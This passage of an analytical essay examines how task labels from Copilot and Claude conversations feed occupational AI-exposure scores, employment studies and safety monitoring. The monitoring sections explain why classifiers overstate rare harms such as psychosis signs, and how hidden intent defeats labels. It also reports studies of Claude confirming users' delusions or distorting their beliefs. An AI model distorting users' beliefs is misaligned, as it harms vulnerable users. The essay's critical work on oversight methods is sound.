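$$a_i = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[f_j \ge 0.05\%] \; c_j \, s_j \, w_{ij}$$

The first factor is 1 if the activity's share of Copilot use, $f_j$, reaches 0.05%, and 0 otherwise. The completion rate $c_j$ is the fraction of conversations in which a classifier judged that Copilot completed the user's task. The scope share $s_j$ is the fraction in which GPT-4o judged that Copilot showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The last factor is the importance weight. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate one score from users' goals and another from the AI's actions, and average the two.

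As an invented example, the occupation of online shopkeeper has four activities. Answering customers has an importance of 4 and is relevant to every shopkeeper, so its raw weight is 16. The four raw weights add up to 40, so the final weight of answering customers is 16/40, or 0.40.

| Activity | Weight | Share of use | Completion | Scope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer customers' questions | 0.40 | 0.8% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.216 |
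| Write product descriptions | 0.20 | 2% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.085 |
| Fix computer problems | 0.10 | 0.04% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Pack goods | 0.30 | 0.001% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |

The score is 0.301. Scope is a share of conversations, not of the work, so this doesn't mean that AI can do 30% of the job. The highest score for any real occupation is 0.49, for interpreters and translators.

The shopkeeper's score would rise to 0.333 if the share for computer problems rose from 0.04% to 0.05%, but it wouldn't change if ten times as many people asked for help with answering customers. The cutoff is meant to keep the most popular uses of one consumer chatbot from dominating the scores, but it makes mistakes near 0.05% important. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, 0.05% is 50 conversations. A typical conversation is matched to three user-side activities and counts as a third of a conversation towards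 each, so about 150 matches are enough. An activity that nobody used Copilot for would pass if GPT-4o wrongly matched it to 0.15% of conversations, an error rate far too low for a human check of 100 conversations to measure. Most activities must have a lower error rate, because 205 of the 332 stayed below the cutoff on the user's side, but some of the 127 that passed may have done so by mistake.

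People agree much less about completion and scope than about whether a task is physical. The completion classifier agreed only weakly with people in the WildChat check. For scope, Tomlinson and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.66 between pairs of people and from 0 to 0.49 between GPT-4o and a person, with 34 to 90 ratings per comparison. They take the correlation between an activity's scope and its share of use (0.64 on the user's side) as a sign that the scope ratings measure something real. But GPT-4o could also produce that correlation by rating familiar, general activities as broader.

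The completion and scope ratings, which people found hardest to reproduce, have little effect on how most occupations rank, but they help determine which ones make the top ten. A ranking based only on which activities pass the cutoff would put 94% of pairs of occupations in the same order as the full score (a Kendall correlation of 0.88). Adding completion and scope raises customer service representatives from 35th to 7th and telemarketers from 69th to 8th. It also moves graphic designers and animators from the top 3% to the middle of the ranking, because Copilot often failed at visual design in 2024.

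### How much use counts as use

The same labels can produce almost any estimate of how much of the workforce AI has reached, depending on the cutoff for counting an activity. Tomlinson and colleagues calculated how many workers have at least half of their work, weighted by importance, in activities that people use Copilot for. Almost no workers qualify if an activity must make up at least 1% of all use to count, but almost all do if the cutoff is 0.01%. The average share across the 332 activities is only 0.3%, so a 1% cutoff excludes most of them, while 0.01% of the sample is just ten conversations. They conclude that usage data alone can't support claims about how much of the workforce AI has reached.

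One of their examples is the finding by Handa and colleagues that about 36% of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, about 11% for at least half, and 4% for at least three-quarters. A task counted as using AI if it passed Anthropic's privacy minimum of 15 conversations from five accounts. In a sample of one million conversations, that cutoff is 0.0015%, which is far too low to show meaningful adoption in an occupation.

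The 36% also depends on sample size. A task that comes up once in 200,000 conversations will appear about five times in a million, which is too few for the task to count. In ten million it will appear about 50 times and probably count. Anthropic could therefore have reported a higher figure by drawing a larger sample, even if people used Claude in the same way.

Handa and colleagues compare their results with a forecast in *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, that 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. For the forecast, people and GPT-4 rated which O\*NET tasks a language model could speed up by half. In the Claude data, about 57% of occupations had some use in at least a tenth of their tasks, which Handa and colleagues describe as "potentially trending toward" the forecast. But the forecast is a share of workers, while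 the Claude figure is a share of occupations and would change with the cutoff, so the gap between them doesn't measure how far adoption has to go.

Changes in the scores over time have a similar weakness. Microsoft's average applicability score rose over the nine months of its data, mainly because more activities passed the cutoff. But another analysis of Copilot over the same period found that individual users were doing fewer kinds of task, so Tomlinson and colleagues think the pool of users had probably changed. The rise is therefore weak evidence that AI had become applicable to more of people's work.

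### Anthropic's observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, built a score for Anthropic called *observed exposure*. It combines the labels with predictions from *GPTs are GPTs*, which rate a task 1 if a language model alone could double its speed, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. A task counts as covered if its rating is at least 0.5 and people use Claude for it at work often enough. According to Steele and Cruz, the usage threshold is 0.0025% of Claude traffic, or 100 queries.

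A covered task gets half weight if people use Claude only to augment their work and full weight if they only automate it. With $A_t$ as the share of automated use, its score is:

$$e_t = 0.5 + 0.5A_t$$

The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. Suppose one covered task takes 40% of the working week and 60% of its use is automated, while another takes 20% of the week and 20% of its use is automated. Their scores are 0.8 and 0.6. If no other task is covered, the occupation's exposure is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 44%.

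Computer programmers have the highest exposure, at 75%, and data entry keyers have 67%. About 30% of workers are in occupations with zero exposure, such as cooks and lifeguards. Their tasks were too rare in the Claude data to pass the cutoff, so some of these workers may still use AI.

The report's best-known comparison is between what AI could do and what people use it for. For Computer and Mathematical occupations, the theoretical figure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Some of this gap, which Anthropic presents as room for growth, comes from the formula. If people used Claude for every feasible task in these occupations, but only to augment their work, observed exposure could not exceed 50%.

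Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge "judgment calls involved at every step", including how to weight automation and how much use counts as significant. They report that the rank correlation between occupations' scores is extremely high across many alternative choices. This supports the order of the occupations but not the 33% figure.

### The scores in employment research

In the simplest test, Massenkoff and McCrory compared their exposure scores with the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten points of exposure. They found no such relationship for the theoretical ratings alone, which suggests that the usage labels add information. But the relationship is slight, and the BLS figures are forecasts rather than observed job losses.

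They then used the Current Population Survey to compare workers in the most exposed quarter with those with zero exposure. The gap in unemployment had hardly changed since the release of ChatGPT, and they estimate they could have detected a change of about one percentage point. Setting the cutoff for "most exposed" anywhere from the median to the 95th percentile didn't change this conclusion, so it doesn't depend on the exact scores. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, but this result was barely statistically significant, and the survey may measure job changes less accurately than unemployment.

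In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the most influential study of young workers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records from the company ADP and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6% to 16%. Massenkoff and McCrory explain that the two figures come from different comparisons. The 6% is relative to no growth, while the 16% comes from comparing similar workers in different occupations at the same firm.

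Brynjolfsson and co-authors used both the theoretical ratings and Anthropic's labels. According to Steele and Cruz's summary, employment fell in the occupations most exposed to tasks that AI can fully automate, not just assist with. If this is right, how people use AI matters more for young workers than how much they use it. The fall in employment appears in payroll records and doesn't depend on a classifier, but the link to automation depends on what Anthropic's classifier counts as automation.

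The automation label describes the form of a conversation. It covers both handing over a whole task and relaying results, such as error messages, until the task is done. The conversation in which the shop owner pasted in an error message and needed several attempts to fix the website would probably count as automation. So would one in which a professional web developer did the same to work faster, though the owner might otherwise have hired a developer.

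The split also varies with the product. Steele and Cruz report that automation made up about 40% of queries to Claude's consumer chatbot in August 2025, but 70% of queries that software sent through Anthropic's developer interface (API). An occupation can therefore look more automated because programmers have built tools for its tasks. Steele and Cruz also found that most tasks had similar numbers of automated and augmented queries, partly because 85% of tasks had no queries. They consider the distinction useful mainly for the few tasks that lean strongly one way. Random mistakes in the labels would weaken any contrast between automated and augmented occupations, so such mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the finding about young workers.

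A more serious rival explanation is remote work, because exposed occupations also tend to be ones that can be done remotely. Steele and Cruz cite research by Lambert and Schindler on job postings and new hires in four countries, which found that remote work explained the fall in entry-level employment better than AI did. The correlation between whether a job can be done remotely and whether AI can do it was 0.7. The two effects are hard to separate using any score that ranks computer-based occupations highest.

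### The same regression with different scores

Yin and Ogut tested how much such results depend on the source of the score. They ran the same regression of employment on exposure, using 13.1 million survey observations from 2015 to 2024, and changed only the exposure measure. Across ten measures from Claude and Copilot, the largest estimated fall in employment was 1.9 times the smallest. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall of 0.12 percentage points using the first release of Claude data and 0.22 using the latest. When they built the measure from API data instead of consumer data, the estimates changed from negative to positive but were not statistically significant.

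Yin and Ogut attribute this to differences between the products' users, because the same classifier labeled both kinds of Claude data. Their evidence doesn't isolate that cause, since the classifier may make different mistakes on API requests than on chats, and the labels describe tasks, not the users' occupations. Whatever the cause, an economist who treats one release of one company's scores as a fixed property of occupations may get a different answer from the next release.

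They also propose a correction, replacing each occupation's share of conversations with its share of employment. This shrinks the estimated effect on employment by 93%, to about zero, for the measure based on Anthropic's data, and by 42% for the one based on Copilot's. The most exposed occupations become customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, instead of statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries. These occupations seem to rise partly because they are large, which has little to do with whether AI can do their work. The correction is therefore more useful as evidence that the original estimates are fragile than as a guide to which jobs are exposed.

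### What agreement between rankings proves

Microsoft's applicability scores correlate at 0.73 with the human predictions in *GPTs are GPTs* when larger occupations get more weight. The annotators made their predictions before the Copilot conversations took place, so the agreement is some evidence that both measure something real. But both describe an occupation by its O\*NET tasks. If O\*NET makes a job look more physical than it is, both scores will be too low, and this shared error will increase the correlation.

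A few broad differences between occupations can also produce much of such a correlation. Suppose half of all workers have office jobs and half have manual jobs, and the two groups' averages on both measures are two within-group standard deviations apart. The overall correlation would be 0.5 even if the measures were uncorrelated within each group. Two measures with a correlation of 0.73 can therefore still differ substantially on how exposed editors are compared with accountants.

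Usage-based scores agree less well with evidence from outside O\*NET's task lists. Yin and Ogut found that no usage-based score had a correlation above 0.41 with the share of workers in each occupation who said in a survey that they used AI at work. The survey has few respondents in many occupations, which probably explains some of the shortfall. The scores also measure something slightly different, since a task can be common in chatbot conversations even if few people who do it for a living use AI for it.

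Scores that rank occupations similarly can still differ on important patterns, such as the relationship with wages. In earlier measures, including the one from *GPTs are GPTs*, better-paid occupations strongly tended to be more exposed. In Microsoft's data, the correlation with wages is only 0.13. Tomlinson and colleagues think part of the difference arises because earlier studies gave small and large occupations equal weight. Without employment weights, the correlation in Microsoft's data rises to 0.17 for user goals and 0.32 for AI actions.

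Many occupations can also change position even when the rank correlation is high. Anthropic's first and fifth data releases, 14 months apart, have a rank correlation of 0.85, but Yin and Ogut found that 41.8% of occupations had moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Only 4.4% had moved by two quarters or more. The ranking can separate programmers from roofers, but a study that compares the top quarter with the rest may have quite different occupations in that quarter depending on the release it uses.

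### Lists of jobs "at risk"

BLS now uses the Microsoft and Anthropic scores in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, last updated in August 2026. The agency converted these scores and three theoretical measures to percentile ranks, took the median of the theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage-based ranks, and used a clustering program to sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

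Using ranks avoids the problem with cutoffs, but the resulting categories only compare occupations with each other. Some occupations would be rated "very high" even if AI were of little use in any job. BLS warns that the categories are not forecasts of employment, wages or the replacement of workers, and that the usage data don't directly show whether people in an occupation used AI on the job.

Press reports often describe these scores less carefully. Fortune (2026) presented Anthropic's scores as a map of "which jobs AI is actively performing". But a programming task counts as covered once Claude has received about a hundred work-related queries that match it, however many programmers still do it themselves. Programmers' score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that AI does three-quarters of their work, or that three-quarters of them are about to lose their jobs.

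Reading Microsoft's scores as a ranking of jobs at risk would be just as misleading. Passenger attendants score 0.376, slightly above data scientists at 0.357, probably because attendants spend much of their time giving people information, which chatbots also often do. The score has no separate term for the rest of the job, such as being physically present on the train.

Employment can grow even in occupations with high exposure. According to TechInformed, BLS projects that employment in computer and mathematical occupations will grow by 7% and that the number of data scientists will grow by 35%, in part because of demand for AI systems. Tomlinson and colleagues give the older example of cash machines, which took over one of bank tellers' main tasks. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose.

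## Using task labels to watch for harm

Economists mostly study common uses of AI, such as programming. People who look for harm care about uses that may make up one conversation in a thousand or fewer. An error rate that would hardly affect programming's share can make the figure for such a rare use many times too high. AI companies and governments use labels for safety in three ways, and each needs a different kind of accuracy:

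| Purpose | Example | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how common a risky use is | The share of users who show signs of a mental-health emergency | Extremely high specificity, or precise knowledge of the error rates |
| Noticing that AI is entering high-stakes work | AI agents that can make payments | A method that stays the same, so that a rise reflects a real change |
| Finding individual cases for review | A user who is planning to hurt someone | High recall, with few enough false alarms for reviewers to keep up |

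A classifier can work well for finding harmful conversations but poorly for measuring how common they are. If it flags ten harmless conversations for every harmful one and misses none, a review team can discard the false alarms, but the share of conversations it flags is 11 times the true rate of harm.

### One conversation in a thousand

Suppose that 0.1% of conversations involve a particular risky use, and that a classifier has a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are real cases, and the classifier finds 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which adds 999 false alarms. The observed rate is:

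$$\frac{90 + 999}{100{,}000} \approx 1.1\%$$

That is about 11 times the true rate, and only 8% of the flagged conversations (90 of 1,089) are real cases.

Recall has almost no effect on this figure. If the classifier found only half of the real cases, the observed rate would still be 1.05%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) shows why by writing the error as a fraction of the true rate $\theta$, with $f$ for the false-alarm rate ($1-s$):

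$$\frac{p-\theta}{\theta} = \frac{f}{\theta} - (1 - r + f)$$

In the example, the first term is 10 and the second is 0.11. The rarer the category, the more the first term dominates.

The table shows how the result changes with specificity if recall stays at 0.9:

| Specificity | Observed rate (true rate 0.1%) | Flagged conversations that are real cases |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.09% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.19% | 47% |
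| 99.99% | 0.10% | 90% |

To come within a fifth of the true rate, the classifier could flag at most three in 10,000 harmless conversations, a specificity of 99.97%. Confirming that would take far more human labels than the published checks of task classifiers have used. When people check $n$ items and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (the *rule of three*). People would therefore have to read about 10,000 harmless conversations and find no false alarms.

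Trends in rare categories are just as unreliable. If the risky use doubled to 0.2% of conversations, the observed rate would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%. A fall in specificity from 99% to 98.9% would raise the observed rate by about the same amount, even if people's behavior did not change.

Analysts can in principle correct the measured share of harmful conversations for labelling errors, but they need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. Suppose people audit 1,000 harmless conversations and find ten false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the corrected share of harmful conversations could be anywhere from zero to about 0.7%.

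Having people read the flagged conversations is more efficient. If they read 1,000 of those, they could estimate that the cases the classifier found make up 0.09% of all conversations, give or take 0.02 percentage points. They would still need many more labels to estimate how many cases it missed. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), people checked 4,800 conversations that a language model had labelled non-toxic and a second program had not marked as doubtful. They found four toxic ones, a rate of 0.083% with a 95% interval from 0.023% to 0.213%. For a category with a true rate of 0.1%, an interval that wide would be almost twice the rate itself.

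Uncorrected figures can be far too high even when a category isn't especially rare. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to label UK police incident logs. The model labelled 12.8% of them as showing some evidence of substance misuse, but the estimate fell to 5.0% after human review and a statistical correction. Only one person reviewed the labels, so the 5.0% depends on their judgement.

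### OpenAI's estimates of mental-health emergencies

The best-known figures of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October 2025:

| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

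*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around that time. On that basis, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI did not publish the recall or specificity behind these estimates, but it warned that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. It compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

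The figure for psychosis and mania is one message in 10,000. If that figure is not corrected for classifier errors, a classifier with a specificity of 99.99% would have produced it even if no user had any symptoms. Specificity would have to be about 99.995% for at least half of the flags to be correct. To confirm that specificity by the rule of three, people would need to check 60,000 harmless messages without finding a false alarm.

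False alarms can inflate the share of users even more than the share of messages. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a user counts as soon as one message is flagged. False alarms would account for a tenth of the reported 0.01% of messages. But someone who sends 50 messages a week would have a 0.05% chance of being counted by mistake, which is most of the reported 0.07% of users. OpenAI doesn't explain how it got from messages to users, so its method may avoid this problem.

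The two figures for suicide also measure different things. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Readers therefore can't use the two figures to work out how many such messages each person sends.

OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable. These figures don't measure how often clinicians would agree that a message shows signs of mania, so they aren't a check of the prevalence estimates. The agreement was also modest for a choice between two answers, corresponding to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54 if half of the responses were desirable.

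OpenAI said that its estimates might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and described new tests with simulated long conversations, but neither it nor a further safety update in May gave new prevalence figures. The public can't tell from these announcements whether such emergencies have become more or less common. The 2025 estimates still support the conclusion that ChatGPT needs to handle them well, because even if only one in ten of the flagged users had symptoms of psychosis or mania, that would be 56,000 people a week.

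### A rare label at Anthropic

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, published more about how they tested their classifier. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, they found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076%. An example would be Claude confirming a user's delusion about a government plot.

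A small model first removed conversations that were unlikely to be relevant, which left 110,233, or about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these as none, mild, moderate or severe. Screening limits false alarms because the larger model can't wrongly flag conversations that were already removed. But if it wrongly rated 1% of the remaining conversations as severe, the roughly 1,100 false alarms would make up 0.074% of the whole sample and could account for almost the entire finding.

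The human check was too small to rule this out. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and Claude gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time. It was within one level 96% of the time, but a moderate case that Claude rated severe would count toward that 96%. Even if Claude had wrongly rated none of the 50 as severe, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be as high as 6%, by the rule of three.

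Sharma and colleagues also tried to identify cases where harm had actually occurred, for example because a user had acted on a false belief. They found signs of this kind of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations. They had tested this classifier on only a handful of real examples, but argue that its false-alarm rate is probably low, since otherwise it would have flagged many more conversations. The low number of flags does mean that the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.048%, but every flag could still be false. The published 95% interval, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for sampling error.

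### What the tests of Clio measured

Anthropic also uses Clio, the tool behind its first occupational study, to look for misuse. Clio groups similar conversations without a preset list, so staff can find problems they hadn't thought to look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI at first missed the scale of disturbing conversations because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, and not yet for psychological distress.

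Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested Clio on invented conversations whose topics they knew. It correctly sorted 94% of 19,476 ordinary conversations into 20 categories, and 84% of 19,488 concerning ones into 18. They attribute part of the difference to overlapping categories and to Claude's tendency to avoid harmful material, which may also have lowered the quality of the invented conversations.

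Neither test measured how well Clio finds rare harm in ordinary traffic. In the second, every conversation was about something concerning, so Clio only had to tell one kind of harm from another. No category was rare either, since each contained about 5% of the conversations. If the 6% of errors in the first test were spread evenly over the 19 wrong categories, each category would wrongly receive about 0.3% of the other conversations. That hardly matters for a category with 5% of the traffic, but in one with 0.1%, false alarms would outnumber real cases by about three to one.

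Tamkin and colleagues also had people and Claude rate how concerning 200 real conversations were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84. However, Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged half of these conversations, and a sample with so many extreme cases is easier to rank than ordinary traffic, in which nearly everything is harmless.

They then used Claude's ratings to check the company's existing safety classifiers. For each group of similar conversations, they compared the average rating with the share that the safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. The groups where the two disagreed were the most useful, because they suggested specific mistakes:

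- **Likely false alarms:** requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.
- **Likely misses:** translations of sexually explicit text, and role-play with sensitive themes, of which the classifiers had flagged only 31%.

A correlation of 0.71 is weak evidence that either method is accurate, since both could miss the same harm. But for this purpose Anthropic only needed a short list of groups for people to examine, so the rates didn't have to be accurate. A few wrong entries would only have wasted some of the reviewers' time.

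In one case of misuse that Clio uncovered, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts, which the company banned. An occupational classifier would probably have labeled these conversations as ordinary marketing work.

### Finding individual cases

A company that wants to find individual cases must accept false alarms to avoid missing people in danger. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of 20,000 conversations with a mental-health chatbot, shows one way to do this. For one batch, the researchers ran a language model over each conversation several times. Psychologists reviewed a conversation if the model found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in at least a quarter of the runs and the chatbot's own safety classifier had found none. Clinicians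 also read 600 random conversations without seeing the automatic labels. The study used the rule of three to put an upper limit on missed cases, which is 0.5% for 600 conversations, or up to 100 missed cases in the full 20,000.

Such a review is much harder on a general chatbot. With 100 million conversations a day, the classifier with 99% specificity would flag 1.1 million. At 99.99%, it would still flag 100,000, most of them real cases. OpenAI sends conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others to a small team that can ban accounts, according to its *Helping people when they need it most*. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content. A better classifier would waste less of reviewers' time, but they would still have to decide which real cases to read first.

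### AI agents in consequential work

Labels can also show whether AI is moving into work where mistakes can have serious consequences. Stein looked for this in the 177,436 tools for AI agents, using two further classifications. The first sorted the tools by direct impact. *Perception* tools read data, *reasoning* tools analyse it, and *action* tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money. People agreed with Claude's classification in 81% of cases. The second used an O\*NET survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Stein counted a tool as high-stakes if the matching occupation scored above 75 out of 100.

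Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration, but high-stakes financial occupations had more of them than expected from the overall pattern. Servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

That is a 34-fold increase, but the total number of agent tools grew 36-fold over the same period. Payments may therefore have remained about the same small share of what agents can do. The absolute number may still matter more to a financial regulator, and Stein's monitoring was part of a trial with British financial authorities.

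The stakes scores are less informative, because they describe a whole occupation rather than what the tool does. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually handle the less consequential parts of the work. Medical tools process images, for example, but don't authorise prescriptions. The scores can also understate the stakes. A server that can grade students in bulk counts as low-stakes, though a wrong grade can matter a lot to a student.

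General-purpose tools are a bigger problem because their label is the same whatever an agent does with them. An agent can use a web browser to read the news or to empty a bank account. The share of downloads that went to general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50%. If this continues, regulators will learn less and less from a list of tools about what agents are doing.

Downloads are also a rough measure of use. Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. Each download of a server with one payment tool and nine balance-checking tools would therefore count as one action and nine perceptions, even if people installed it only to make payments. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

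### Why an occupation says little about danger

O\*NET describes legitimate jobs, so a classifier that must choose an O\*NET task will label a harmful request as the nearest legitimate task. A chemistry teacher, a factory's safety officer and someone planning an attack may all ask about the same reaction, and both security staff and intruders test networks for weaknesses.

The label leaves out the user's intent, which even the full transcript may not reveal. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request can look ordinary until someone reads it alongside earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, sometimes from a separate conversation. OpenAI now has a model write short, temporary notes about such signs so that ChatGPT can consider them later. A label for a single message or conversation can't provide that earlier context.

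A task label also leaves out the user's skill. An expert may learn nothing new from an answer that gives a beginner the missing step. The label doesn't show the outcome either, so a conversation in which the chatbot refused to help can get the same label as one in which it gave full instructions.

An occupational category's share of conversations can change independently of the number of dangerous conversations in it. Suppose 1% of conversations are about chemistry, and one in 10,000 of those is dangerous. During exam season, the chemistry share might rise to 1.5% with no increase in dangerous conversations. If the dangerous conversations increased tenfold and nothing else changed, the share would rise only from 1% to 1.0009%.

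Privacy rules remove many rare uses from published data. Under the rules in Anthropic's first study, a task with 14 conversations out of a million would disappear from the results, and so would one with 1,000 conversations from only four accounts. Google's minimum of ten users per cluster has the same effect. A dangerous use may involve only a few people, so a task's absence from the published data doesn't mean that nobody is using AI for it. Anthropic lifts the minimum group sizes when it runs Clio for safety, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Outside researchers who rely on the published tables can't do either.

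Labeling errors are not random when users hide a harmful purpose, because the most dangerous conversations may then be the most likely to be labeled harmless.

### Where cheap signals help

Despite these problems, labels can help a company decide where to look for harm. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for about $49. A person who spent one minute on each would need almost 1,700 hours. At that price, a company can repeat the analysis whenever something changes. Anthropic ran Clio after it released a model that could operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections. Most of the groups of election-related conversations were harmless, such as explanations of the political system, but Anthropic reviewed some more closely and removed accounts as a result.

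AI reviewers can also find problems that users didn't report. OpenAI describes using them to look for faults in its models' behaviour across millions of conversations. Users seemed unable to notice some of the faults the reviewers found.

Public data can give outsiders early signals too. Stein's dataset includes an unofficial tool from December 2024 for connecting agents to Google Calendar. Anthropic added a similar feature to its chatbot four months later, and OpenAI did so eight months after the unofficial tool appeared. A regulator who sees payment tools spreading in the same way can interview companies and ask for usage data before most consumers have access to those tools.

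False alarms can still help track harm. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* found that the content its classifier wrongly flagged usually came close to breaking the rules. A rise in flagged content might therefore show that users are seeing more unpleasant material, even if the published percentage overstates how much content breaks the rules.

Ordinary topic labels can make human review much more efficient. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software development. If these rates are right, a reviewer will find about 80 worrying conversations in 1,000 about relationships, but fewer than ten in 1,000 about software. The classifier that rated the conversations may overrate distortion in emotional language, which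 would exaggerate the difference, but reviewers would soon notice this as they read. They should also read a random sample from the apparently safe topics, because software development alone makes up about 40% of Claude's traffic, and a company that never checks it can't discover harm the classifier misses there.
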